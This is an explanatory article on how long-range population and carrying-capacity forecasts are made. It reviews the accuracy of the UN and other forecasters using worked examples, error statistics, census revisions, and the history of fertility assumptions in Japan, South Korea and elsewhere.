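# Track Records and Revision Histories of Long-Range Population and Carrying-Capacity Forecasts

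## How long-range population forecasts are made and judged

A long-range population forecast estimates how many people will live in a country, a region or the world several decades from now. Demographers have published such forecasts for about a century. Estimates of how many people the Earth could support are older and are a different kind of claim. Governments use population forecasts to plan schools, pensions and water supplies. About a quarter of the indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals rely on the UN's population data, according to *Global population to peak this century* by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Enough target dates have passed that old forecasts can be compared with the actual populations.

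The best-known series comes from the UN Population Division, an office of the UN Secretariat founded in 1946. The 2024 edition is the twenty-eighth since 1951, according to the methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). According to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, an issue of a newsletter on UN politics, the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, ordered the work in 1947 because he wanted "accurate human accounting". Two research groups publish rival figures. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which works with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), projects population by level of schooling as well as by age and sex, since women with more schooling tend to have fewer children. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington studied disease before it took up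 population forecasting, and it derives future fertility from women's schooling and access to contraception. Both groups have generally projected a smaller world population for 2100 than the UN has.

On 11 July 2024, the United Nations (2024) announced its current figures of 8.2 billion people in 2024, a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and 10.2 billion in 2100. The figure for 2100 is six per cent lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier. A new edition was due in July 2026, but The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), a post by an advocacy group, and [Re]Group both report that it was postponed to 2027, at least partly because of funding cuts. In October 2026, the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition on its home page as its flagship report.

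### The cohort-component method

The UN has made its country projections since 1963 with the cohort-component method, which is also the most common method among demographers generally. Underneath it is an identity that no population can violate:

population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

The method applies this to each age group separately because birth and death rates differ greatly by age. In a made-up example that counts only women and girls and ignores migration, a country starts with 100 million aged 0–24, 60 million aged 25–49 and 30 million aged 50–74.

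Now assume that in each 25-year step, 90% of the youngest group survive into the middle group, 80% of the middle group survive into the oldest, and nobody in the oldest group survives. Women who begin a step in the youngest group have on average 1.1 daughters who are alive at the end of it (most of these women reach childbearing age during the step). Women who begin in the middle group have on average 1.0.

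After one step, the youngest group contains only new daughters, numbering 100 × 1.1 + 60 × 1.0 = 170 million. The middle group holds the surviving girls, 100 × 0.9 = 90 million, and the oldest holds 60 × 0.8 = 48 million. The second step applies the same rates to the new numbers, so the youngest group becomes 170 × 1.1 + 90 × 1.0 = 277 million.

| Age group | Start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
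|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 100 | 170 | 277 |
| 25–49 | 60 | 90 | 153 |
| 50–74 | 30 | 48 | 72 |
| All women (millions) | 190 | 308 | 502 |

A real projection also includes men (usually 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls) and adds or subtracts migrants at each age. The UN Population Division does this by single years of age, in one-year steps, for 237 countries and areas, and sums the results. Migration cancels out in the world total because each person who leaves one country enters another.

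The Division itself points out that this method is incomplete until somebody supplies the future rates. The forecasting consists entirely of choosing those rates, which here are 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The choices matter more later in the forecast. Of the 308 million women in the example after 25 years, 138 million were already alive at the start, so a forecaster could miscount them only by getting deaths wrong. After 50 years, that is true of only 72 million out of 502 million. The rest depend on assumptions about births, including births to women who were not yet born at the start.

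A forecast can also go wrong by starting from the wrong numbers, which demographers call base error. Suppose the census missed some girls and the youngest group really held 105 million. The starting total is then 2.6% too low. Even with perfectly correct rates, the error grows to 3.7% after 50 years, because the missing girls had daughters. The UN's published uncertainty ranges allow for doubt about future rates and, since 2022, about past fertility, but not about the size of the starting population.

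### Fertility, replacement and momentum

Of the three components, fertility has the largest effect on long-range forecasts. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through all her childbearing years at the current birth rates for each age. Demographers calculate it by adding up one year's birth rates for women aged 15, 16, 17 and so on. The global rate has fallen from more than 5 in the 1960s to about 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

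Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman at which a population replaces itself in the long run without migration. It is about 2.1 in rich countries, rather than 2, because slightly more boys than girls are born, so a woman needs about 2.05 births on average to have one daughter, and because a few daughters die before they can have children themselves. More daughters die young in poor countries, so the world figure is slightly higher.

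Demographers also express the same idea as the net reproduction rate, the average number of daughters a newborn girl will have, allowing for her chance of dying before she has them. A rate of 1 is replacement level. In the made-up country, girls have an average of 1.1 daughters each in one step, and the 90% who survive to the next step have an average of 1.0 more. The rate is therefore 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.0, so each generation of women is twice as large as the last.

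If fertility there falls by half overnight, to 0.55 and 0.5 daughters, the net reproduction rate becomes 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, which is exactly replacement level. The population still grows from 190 million to 223 million after 25 years and 240 million after 50, then settles near 235 million, about 24% above where it began. The youngest group shrinks at once, from 100 million to 85 million, but the 100 million girls already born grow up and move into age groups that earlier, smaller generations had filled with only 60 million and 30 million women.

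This is population momentum. It also works in reverse, so a country with few young people can keep shrinking for decades after its fertility returns to replacement. The UN isolates the effect in a scenario that applies the experiment just described to real age structures, with fertility at replacement from 2024, constant mortality and no migration. BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*, a Kazakh news report, covers the 2026 figures of the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation. Fertility is at or below replacement in 121 countries and areas, but the Bureau expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now. Immigration accounts for part of this in some places, but in India, Mexico, Nepal and the Philippines the main reason is that about a quarter of the population is under 15.

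Because of momentum, forecasters' disagreements about fertility today also make little difference to their population totals for a long time. [Re]Group projects that world fertility will fall below replacement in 2036, roughly half a century before the UN's peak. An August 2026 paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague, summarised in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), suggests that this may already be happening in 2026. Even so, their model projects another thirty years of population growth, to a peak of 9 billion in 2056. That is 1.3 billion below the UN's peak of 10.3 billion, but for some time population counts alone won't show which forecast was right.

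### Projection and forecast

Demographers often insist that they make projections rather than forecasts. Strictly, a projection is the population that follows from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. It is correct if the arithmetic is correct, whatever happens afterwards. Our World in Data likewise calls the UN's numbers "projections, not predictions".

Some of the UN's projections show what would follow from a set of assumptions rather than what the UN expects to happen. World Population Prospects 2024 contains thirteen scenarios. In the high and low scenarios, fertility in every country ends up half a child per woman above or below the medium scenario. In another, fertility jumps to replacement level everywhere in 2024. The UN does not think this happened, so it would be unfair to count it as a forecasting error.

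To build the medium variant, its central projection, the UN Population Division simulates several thousand possible paths for fertility, mortality and migration in each country, based on that country's past and the experience of other countries in similar conditions. It then takes the mean of the paths for fertility and mortality, and the median for migration. In the glossary to the same report, the Division describes such a mean path as "representing the most likely outcome". This wording is loose, since an average need not be the most likely value, but the intended meaning is clear. The Division also gives probabilities, and in a note to its chart of world population it says it expects the future trend to lie inside the range shown "with a probability of 95 per cent". In its summary of results, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this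 century at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's outlook of a decade earlier.

An organisation that gives odds on the future is forecasting. It therefore seems fair to judge a medium variant as a forecast whenever its publisher presents it as the most likely path, but not to judge purely illustrative scenarios this way. The Division asks users to look at the ranges as well as the central figure, which is a good reason to grade the ranges too. A more serious defence of an inaccurate forecast is that a forecast can change what it describes, for instance when a government responds to an alarming figure by starting a family-planning programme. But anyone whose forecasts people act on could make this defence, and it needs evidence in each case.

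### Carrying capacity

Carrying capacity is the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely under stated conditions. It is easy to confuse with a population forecast because both are expressed in billions of people. A forecast can be checked against a population count when its date arrives, but an estimate of carrying capacity has no date. The estimate describes how many people could live with a given diet, technology and standard of living, and the actual population may never come near it.

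The stated conditions do a great deal of the work. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, whom dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* interviewed, holds that what matters most is how people produce and consume, more than their number. On his figures the richest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of all resource use, and the poorer half for less than a tenth. With a world population of 8.3 billion, it follows that today's flow of resources would keep about 1.7 billion people at the consumption level of the richest tenth, or more than 40 billion at that of the poorer half. (Neither figure is a carrying capacity, because nothing guarantees that today's flow can last. They only show how far the answer moves with the assumed standard of living.)

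Carrying-capacity estimates are hard to test because they describe the population that can be supported indefinitely. A population of 8 billion does not by itself refute an estimate of 5 billion, since the estimator can reply that humanity is depleting the resources it depends on and that the consequences are still to come. That reply may be true, but it can be tested only if the estimator adds a date by which the consequences should appear.

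### Measuring the errors

For a forecast with a date, the basic measure is the percentage error:

percentage error = 100 × (forecast − outcome) / outcome

A positive error means that the forecast was too high. With several forecasts there are two ways to average, and they measure different things:

bias = the sum of the percentage errors / the number of forecasts

mean absolute error = the sum of the percentage errors without their signs / the number of forecasts

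Suppose a forecaster predicts 54 million people for a country that turns out to have 50 million, 47 million for another that also has 50 million, and 20.2 million for a third that has 20 million. The errors are +8%, −6% and +1%. The bias is (8 − 6 + 1) / 3 = +1%, and the mean absolute error is (8 + 6 + 1) / 3 = 5%. The bias is small because the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. Errors can cancel in a world total too, so the total can be very accurate even when the forecasts for individual countries are badly wrong.

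An error that is small as a percentage of the total population can be a large share of the change the forecaster was trying to predict. The UN expects the population to grow by about 2.1 billion between 2024 and the peak, so a 5% error at the peak, around half a billion people, would be about a quarter of that growth. The population figures used to judge a forecast are also estimates. The 2024 edition drew on 1,910 censuses, 79 more than the previous edition, according to IISD, and the UN revises its estimates of past populations whenever it receives such data. The measured error of a decades-old forecast can therefore rise or fall with these revisions.

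Three further tests need more than a single forecast and its outcome. The first concerns revisions, which are the changes from one edition to the next in the forecast for the same future date. If forecasters already use what they know, revisions should average out to about zero and show no pattern that an outsider could have used to predict them. The second is calibration, or how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ranges with a stated probability of 80%, for example, should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The third concerns incentives, meaning what forecasters stand to gain or lose by being wrong and whether an error in one direction harms them less than an error in the other.

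## How accurate United Nations projections have been

In 1958, the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. Forty years later it expected 6.06 billion for the same date, which made the earlier forecast 3.6% too high. In the US National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000), a panel of demographers compared the UN's world forecasts for 2000, made from 1958 onwards, with the 6.06 billion figure. All of the forecasts were too high, by an average of 2.8%. The 1968 forecast was 7% too high, and no other was off by more than 4%.

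Later editions were about as accurate. Hannah Ritchie's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (Our World in Data, 2023) compares projections from editions since 1968 with the UN's 2022 estimates of world population up to 2020. Most projections were within 1% to 2%, and none was off by more than 5%. Errors below 1% mean little, because the UN and US Census Bureau estimates of the 2023 world population differed by 0.8%, or 66 million people.

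The UN's first forecasts, from the early 1950s, were too low, but the panel could not check them against the 2000 population because they stopped at 1980. In *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, the demographer Keilman (1998) examined the UN's forecasts from 1951 to 1988 and found that the first two started from too small a population and then projected growth that was too slow. Frank Notestein, later the first director of the Population Division, was much further off in 1944, when he advised planners to assume "at least 3 billion people by the year 2000". Buettner (2020), a former assistant director of the Division, calls this a spectacular failure in *World Population Prospects*, a history of the UN series.

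So "all too high" describes only the forecasts made from 1958 on, for one target year. These forecasts are not independent tests, because they all concern the same date. Fertility fell faster than expected in several countries during the 1990s, and that alone would have shifted all their errors in the same direction.

### Errors for individual countries

Forecasts for single countries have been much less accurate. The National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000), the technical appendix to the panel's work, has the fullest set of figures. It compares nine sets of forecasts made between 1972 and 1994 (four by the UN, four by the World Bank and one by the US Census Bureau) with the UN's 1998 estimates for up to 219 countries. Every country has equal weight.

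| Years ahead | Bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | +0.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | +1.5% | 6.9% |
| 15 | +2.4% | 9.4% |
| 20 | +3.4% | 12.2% |
| 25 | +3.5% | 14.2% |
| 30 | +5.8% | 17.2% |

A few very large errors raise these averages. The median error was about 2% at five years and grew by roughly two percentage points with every further five years. At ten years, forecasts for eight countries in ten were within 10% of the later estimate. At thirty years, forecasts were more than 30% too high for one country in ten and more than 20% too low for another one in ten.

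Some of the largest errors followed wars and sudden upheavals. The analysts identified about two dozen countries, among them Kuwait, Lebanon, Liberia and Bosnia-Herzegovina, whose annual growth rate had changed by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next. Absolute errors for these countries were two to three times as large as elsewhere, though the forecasts were no more biased. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors of any region, averaging almost 25% in projections 25 years ahead, largely because of unpredicted migration.

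### Why the world total comes out better

Much of the difference arises because country errors cancel out. At five years the average country forecast was off by 4.8%, but the bias was only 0.8%. Bulatao, who summarised the Council's findings in 2001, puts the average country error at seven or eight times the world error for forecasts of 5 to 15 years. World forecasts are also more accurate because forecasters take the most care over the largest countries. Twenty-year forecasts were off by an average of 19% for countries with under a million people but only 4% for those with 100 million or more, which held about 60% of the world's population.

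Errors in projected migration between countries always cancel in the world total. Keilman found that the UN had projected too many young adults in Latin America and too few in the United States and Canada. Both errors probably arose in part because the UN underestimated migration from Latin America to those two countries.

Population forecasting is also easier because many of the people being projected are already alive at the start, though this helps less at long horizons. The National Research Council cites 1998 World Bank figures that projected about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050 and would make up a third of the population.

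Another, less reassuring reason is that a population total depends on births minus deaths, so a forecaster who expects too many of both can still get the total about right. Keilman's figures suggest that this happened with the UN's 1958 forecast. Averaged over 1950 to 1990, its world birth rate was too high by 5.5 per thousand people a year, and its death rate by 7.0. For the late 1980s, the UN had assumed 17 deaths per thousand, nearly twice the actual rate of about 9.

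The two errors did not cancel evenly over time. Until 1975 the excess deaths outweighed the excess births, so the projected population grew too slowly. After that the excess births were larger, and it grew too fast. The forecast must therefore have been too low in the mid-1970s and risen above the actual population some time before 2000, when it was 3.6% too high. The 1968 forecast followed a similar pattern, and it shows that accuracy at a single date can be partly luck. Its figure for 1980 was 4.46 billion, very close to the actual 4.44 billion according to Our World in Data. But its projected growth was too slow before 1975 and too fast afterwards, and by 2000 it was the least accurate forecast in the series.

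### Scoring the growth, and comparing with a simple rule

As a share of population growth, the errors are larger. The 1958 forecast started from about 2.5 billion people in 1950. It therefore implied an increase of 3.78 billion by 2000, against an increase of 3.56 billion on the 1998 estimate:

error in growth = 100 × (3.78 − 3.56) / 3.56 = about 6%

That is still good for a fifty-year change. The 1968 forecast looks worse on this measure. It was about 420 million too high, and the population actually grew by roughly 2.8 billion from about 3.3 billion in 1965, so the forecast overstated the increase by about 15%.

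One way to judge the UN's forecasts is to compare them with a much cruder method, which assumes that a population will keep growing at its latest rate. The National Research Council's analysts tested this method for countries, using UN data. They started from the correct populations, so a fair comparison requires correcting the published forecasts for errors in their starting totals.

| Years ahead | Error of published forecasts, corrected | Error of constant growth |
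|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 12.6% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 15.6% | 22.6% |

At five years, the demographers barely beat the rule. At thirty years their errors were about 31% smaller. Their true advantage was probably larger, because the analysts fed the rule growth rates as the UN re-estimated them in 1998, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. (The two columns also don't cover exactly the same set of countries and years, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight.)

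A fair test of a constant-growth rule would use only the growth rates that forecasters had at the time. The UN's 1951 forecast was in effect such a test. According to Keilman, it continued the birth and death rates of 1946–48, which amounts to assuming constant growth. Death rates then fell quickly, and the forecast was too low.

In 1968, world population appeared to be growing at close to 2% a year, a rate at which it doubles in 35 years. Doubling the 1965 population of 3.3 billion gives 6.6 billion for 2000, about 9% above the 1998 estimate. The UN's 1968 forecast, which took far more work, was 7% too high. It was the UN's least accurate, and in this case the cohort-component method removed only about a fifth of the constant-growth rule's error. The constant-growth rule fails whenever the growth rate is about to change, and it failed in opposite directions in 1951 and 1968.

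There is less evidence on whether more ambitious models are more accurate than the UN's. The Council's analysts checked a 1984 model that projected the populations of eight large developing countries using simultaneous equations instead of the standard method. Its forecasts had less upward bias than the UN's 1978 forecast, but its absolute errors were not significantly different. This is limited evidence because it covers only eight countries.

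### Where the errors come from

A country forecast can go wrong through its starting population, fertility, mortality or migration. To separate these, the National Research Council's analysts fitted a regression that explained each forecast's error by the errors in all four. They then left out one source at a time and measured how much explanatory power the regression lost. This gives the share of the variation between countries that each source explains by itself. (Some variation remains that the sources explain only jointly, or not at all, so the shares do not add up to 100%.)

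In five-year forecasts, base error explained 55% of the variation and fertility 4%. In thirty-year forecasts, base error explained 12% and fertility 27%. Mortality never explained more than 6%. Migration explained between 25% and 32% at horizons of 10 to 30 years, with little tendency to rise.

These proportions follow from how the method works. An error in the starting population is present from the outset and matters relatively less as other errors accumulate. Fertility errors compound because children who exist only in the forecast grow up and have children there. Migration errors come mostly from sudden events, which can affect a short forecast as easily as a long one. The forecasters predicted migration poorly at every horizon. In 38% of cases they got its direction wrong, predicting net immigration for countries that had net emigration, or the reverse. When they got the direction right,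 two-thirds of their figures were still at least double the later estimate or at most half of it.

For long-range world totals, the fertility errors matter most. The forecasts put the total fertility rate too high by an average of 0.14 children per woman at five years and 0.30 at twenty. (The next section discusses why.) Errors in estimating fertility at the start of the forecasts accounted for about half of the later fertility error that the analysts could explain. Without good birth registration, demographers were often unsure how many children women were having at the time, and their estimates of the starting rate were off by an average of 0.34 children per woman, ignoring direction.

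Better data improved the forecasts at first. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found that the UN's growth forecasts from the late 1960s had errors about a third smaller than those from the late 1950s. The National Research Council found only weak signs of improvement after 1970 when it compared forecasts that looked the same number of years ahead.

Keilman (1997), in *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections*, the longer report behind his article, tested whether each new edition was more accurate than the last. The average error in the world birth rate was 4.7 births per thousand people lower in the 1963 forecast than in the 1958 forecast. In the next eight rounds, the largest improvement was 1.3, and in three rounds the new forecast was slightly worse than the old one. For the United States and Canada, the new birth-rate forecast was worse in three of the nine rounds.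 Keilman calls the impression "sobering", though the later comparisons may understate the progress because each covers only a few years, which left little time for either forecast to go far wrong.

### Too many children and too few old people

A forecast can also get the total population nearly right but the age structure badly wrong. Keilman compared UN forecasts made since 1965 with later estimates for each five-year age group. The forecasts for Europe and Northern America repeatedly had too many young children, because birth rates fell unexpectedly, and too few old people, because death rates fell faster than the forecasters had assumed. The National Research Council estimated that 15-year forecasts for these two regions combined had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. For ages between about 15 and 64, errors for the major world regions stayed within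 2%.

These two errors partly cancel in the total population, but they make each other worse for anyone planning pensions or schools. If a forecast has 12% too many small children and 12% too few people over 80, its ratio of people over 80 to small children is 21% too low (0.88 / 1.12 = 0.79).

When forecasts for poorer regions included too few old people, bad data were often the cause. Keilman showed this by following each generation through the forecast. If the UN's starting figure for people aged 35–39 in 1950 was 5% too high, its forecast for people aged 40–44 in 1955 would be about 5% too high even if its assumptions were right. He therefore subtracted each generation's starting error from its later errors, which left the part due to wrong assumptions. This removed almost all of the error for Africa and more than half of the error above age 40 for Asia. It changed little for Europe and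 Northern America, where the starting data were good and the errors came from wrong assumptions.

The Soviet Union and China were exceptions to this pattern. Soviet life expectancy stagnated after 1970 and fell for men, so the UN projected too many old people there. It also projected too many old people in China, and its projections of the Chinese age groups under ten were 6% to 15% too low after ten years.

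### The yardstick moves

The UN has revised its past estimates by enough to change these scores. According to the National Research Council, between 1951 and 1996 the UN raised the figure for the 1950 world population in its yearbooks thirteen times and lowered it four times. The first estimate was 2.406 billion. By 2019 the figure was 2.536 billion, which by Buettner's calculation made the first estimate 5.1% too low. The UN made that estimate at almost the same time as the population it described, but the error was larger than in its 1958 forecast for 2000.

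Most of that change came from one country. China's 1953 census found so many people that the UN raised its figure for the country by 100 million. A census can also lower an estimate. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million, which, taken at face value, made the expected figure 40% too high. But Buettner reports that UN demographers later judged the 1991 census, like those of 1963 and 2006, to have missed substantial numbers of people, so the forecast was less wrong than it first appeared. Estimates for small countries can change drastically. For decades the UN put Bhutan's 1970 population at about a million, a number the government had supplied when the country joined the UN. After Bhutan's 2005 census, the Population Division cut this to 297,000.

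Revisions like these can change whether a projection looks too high or too low. In 1979, two demographers concluded that the UN had overestimated China's population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Keilman, using data from 1994, concluded that the UN had underestimated it. In between, estimates of China's actual population had risen. The estimate for 1975 rose from 839 million to 895 million within five years.

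Forecasts may look more accurate than they are when there is no new census to check them against. The National Research Council's analysts noticed that forecasts for countries without a census in the 1990s looked less biased after thirty years than forecasts for other countries, at 3% against 7%. They suspected that demographers without new data had made fewer revisions, so the later "estimate" stayed close to the old projection. Missing censuses are still a problem. According to Data For India's *Population projections and their track record*, the UN's starting data for India, now the world's most populous country, are well out of date because its last census was in 2011.

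The forecasts for 2000 should also be rescored, because the UN's 2024 edition puts that year's population at about 6.17 billion, 110 million more than the figure the Council's panel used.

| Forecast made in | Population projected for 2000 | Error against the 1998 estimate | Error against the 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6.28 billion | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| 1968 | about 6.5 billion | +7% | about +5% |
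| 1996 | about 6.1 billion | +1% | about −1% |
| Average of all since 1958 | about 6.2 billion | +2.8% | about +1% |

Against the new estimate, the forecasts are still too high on average, but by only about a third as much as before, and any that were less than 1.8% too high against the old estimate are now too low. Buettner found a similar result when comparing past forecasts for 2000 and 2020 with the UN's 2019 estimates: for each year, some were too high and some too low. The claim that the UN has always overestimated world population growth therefore relies on outdated estimates and leaves out the forecasts of the early 1950s.

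### The dispute over uncounted rural people

One study appeared to cast doubt on the population figures used to judge projections. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, concluded that five widely used population maps underestimated rural population by between 53% and 84%. Such maps divide the land into small squares and estimate how many people live in each. Láng-Ritter and colleagues compared the maps with official counts of the people moved out before land was flooded for 307 large dam projects in 35 countries.

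In a critical reply, *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) calculate that if this were true of rural areas everywhere, the world total would be missing between 1 and 2.6 billion people. All the UN's forecasts for 2000 would then have been far too low.

Koebe and colleagues' most important objection is that the maps do not count anyone. Map-makers usually spread a district's census total over the squares, guided by satellite images of buildings. When the images miss a hamlet, the map places its inhabitants in the nearest larger settlement, but still includes them in the district and national totals. Koebe and colleagues also point out that the study used map figures from about ten years before each dam was finished. For one German reservoir, the project took nearly thirty years and the authorities bought up the settlements soon after it began, so the residents may already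 have left by the date of the map figures.

Some of their other points are weaker. They object that 203 of the 307 sites are in China, but they acknowledge that the overall result was similar when Láng-Ritter and colleagues left China out, although the scores of individual maps changed a good deal. They also emphasize a German reservoir where only about 13 people lived. This example shows how unreliable percentages are for tiny places, but it is weak evidence about the bigger resettlements. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* describes another reply, which attributes the result to a flawed research design. WorldPop produces one of the five maps, so it has a stake in the outcome.

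The objection about misplaced people seems to me the strongest, and one of the study's results supports it. The measured shortfall shrank from 80% in the maps for 2000 to 32% in those for 2010. Better satellite images could produce that improvement if the maps had put people in the wrong squares, but not if censuses had never counted those people. This evidence is uncertain, since the dams behind the two figures may differ, and the remaining 32% could still include some people whom censuses missed. Where statisticians have checked a census directly, the gaps have been much smaller than half. An independent survey after Bangladesh's 2011 census, cited by Data For India, found a net undercount of 3.97%. An undercount of that size worldwide would exceed most of the UN's errors for 2000 but fall well short of a billion people.

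## Fertility assumptions that were too high, and some that were too low

The fertility forecasts of the 1970s to 1990s were too high partly because demographers had poor data on current birth rates. The UN also assumed for a long time that low fertility would not last. In the UN's 1980 projections, fertility in every country eventually reached 2.1 births per woman, even if it had to rise from a lower level.

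The UN has since lowered the level that it expects low-fertility countries to reach in the long run:

| Edition | Long-run births per woman in low-fertility countries |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 2.1 |
| 1990 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | 1.7 or 1.9, depending on the country's rate in 2000 |
| 2017 | about 1.8 |
| 2024 | about 1.6 |

These figures cover different groups of countries, so small differences between them mean little. At least one change went in the other direction. The UN had expected European fertility to stay at 1.85 after reaching that level, but with the statistical model it adopted in 2010, it began to project a slow rise. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) describes that model.

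### How the UN projects fertility

The model has two phases. In the decline phase, next year's fertility depends on this year's:

next year's rate = this year's rate − expected decline at this rate + random disturbance

In past transitions, fertility usually fell fastest soon after the decline began, then more slowly at intermediate levels, and slowest near replacement. The UN Population Division fits a curve of this shape to each country, using the country's own history and the experience of all other countries that have been through a decline. The curve depends mainly on other countries' experience when a country has only just begun its decline, and more on the country's own history when its record is long.

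A country leaves the decline phase when its fertility, averaged over five-year periods, has dropped below 2 and then risen twice in a row. By 2023, 39 countries and areas had done so. From then on, the UN uses a simple time-series model, known as a first-order autoregressive model:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ × (f(t) − μ) + e(t)

Here f(t) is the total fertility rate in year t, and μ is the country's long-run level. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between f(t) and μ that remains a year later, and e(t) is a random disturbance that averages zero. The UN estimates μ separately for each country but also draws on the other countries that have recovered. In the 2024 edition, the average for the 39 is 1.62 in 2100, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.85.

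If a country enters this phase with a rate of 1.0, and μ is 1.62 and ρ is 0.97 (a made-up value), its expected rate a year later is 1.62 + 0.97 × (1.00 − 1.62) = 1.02. Repeating this step gives the path in the second column below. Each of the other columns shows the path with one number changed.

| Years ahead | μ = 1.62, ρ = 0.97 | μ = 1.62, ρ = 0.99 | μ = 1.33, ρ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
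| 10 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 75 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.30 |

The expected path rises in all three columns because μ is above the starting rate. The size of the rise greatly affects population. If replacement fertility is 2.1, each generation is about 48% as large as the one before when fertility stays at 1.0, and about 74% as large when it stays at 1.56.

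For a country still in the decline phase, the UN simulates 2,000 possible futures. In each one, fertility stops falling at a different time and level, and the recovery equation applies from then on. By the end, every simulated future is in the recovery phase, so the UN's projections include an eventual recovery even for countries that have never had one.

The estimate of μ is the weak point because it uses only countries whose fertility has recovered. South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Puerto Rico are not among the 39. The effect is probably smaller than it seems, since a country stays in the recovery group even if its fertility falls again. China is in the group, although Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries*, put its rate at or below one child per woman. Falls like China's should lower the estimates of μ.

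The UN Population Division defends the assumption by noting that fertility rose from very low levels in many countries in Europe and East Asia. But where fertility has long been low with no sign of a rise, the Division projects that it will stay low in the near future, citing research on a "low fertility trap" (the idea that people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves).

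There is also a well-understood reason to expect some recovery in birth rates. When women postpone having children, annual birth rates fall even if each woman eventually has as many children as before, and they rise again once the postponement stops. Demographers call this a tempo effect. It justifies expecting only a partial recovery, because births that women have given up altogether do not return.

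### Recoveries that did not come

Japan has the longest official record of this kind. Its national population institute publishes a new forecast about every five years, each with a central assumption about long-run fertility.

| Forecast published | Rate in the base year | Long-run rate assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1.76 (1985) | 2.00 |
| 1992 | 1.54 (1990) | 1.80 |
| 1997 | 1.42 (1995) | 1.61 |
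| 2002 | 1.36 (2000) | 1.39 |
| 2006 | 1.26 (2005) | 1.26 |
| 2012 | 1.39 (2010) | 1.35 |
| 2017 | 1.45 (2015) | 1.44 |
| 2023 | 1.33 (2020) | 1.36 |

Each of the first four forecasts assumed that fertility would rise from its base-year rate, but each time the rate had fallen by the next forecast's base year. In 2006 the institute assumed no recovery, and fertility then rose for most of a decade, to 1.45 in 2015. The 2017 forecast assumed that it would stay near that level, but it fell to 1.15 in 2024. Japan recorded about 686,000 births that year, and Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a tenth consecutive annual fall in births. Japan's fertility assumptions were therefore repeatedly too high until about 2002. After that, the institute mostly assumed that the latest rate would last, and its forecasts were sometimes too low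 and sometimes too high.

South Korea's statistics office postponed its recovery in a similar way, over a much shorter period:

| Forecast published | Latest annual rate at the time | Recovery assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.24 (2015) | 1.38 by 2050 |
| 2019 | 0.98 (2018) | 1.27 by 2040 |
| 2021 | 0.84 (2020) | 1.21 by 2046 |
| 2023 | 0.78 (2022) | 1.08 by 2050 |

The actual rate fell every year from 2016 to 2023, when it reached 0.72. None of the target dates has arrived, so the long-run assumptions could still turn out right, though 1.38 now looks unlikely. The 2023 forecast was too low at first. It projected a fall to 0.65 in 2025, but the rate rose in both 2024 and 2025, to about 0.8. Two years of increase are little evidence that the forecast will be too low in the long run, since it also assumed a later recovery.

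In a 2016 population plan, written after it ended the one-child policy, China's government expected a fertility rate of about 1.8 by 2020. The rate in the 2020 census was 1.3. Annual births fell from 17.9 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024 and about 7.9 million in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. The figure of 1.8 was partly a policy goal, so it's weaker evidence about forecasting than the Japanese series.

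The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, have to assume a birth rate for the next 75 years. For most of the 2010s they assumed a long-run rate of about 2.0 children per woman. The actual rate fell from 2.12 in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2023, and in 2024 the trustees lowered their assumption to 1.9. That still requires the rate to rise by about 0.3.

Puerto Rico's total fertility rate fell from 2.1 in 2000 to 0.9 in 2021. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (Rosario Santos, Mattei and Pericchi Guerra, 2023) notes that the UN and the US Census Bureau both expected the rate to rise to 1.5 by 2050, and projects that it could instead remain much closer to 1.0. Even assuming that rise, the official forecasts have the island's population falling from 3.8 million in 2000 to slightly above 2 million in 2050.

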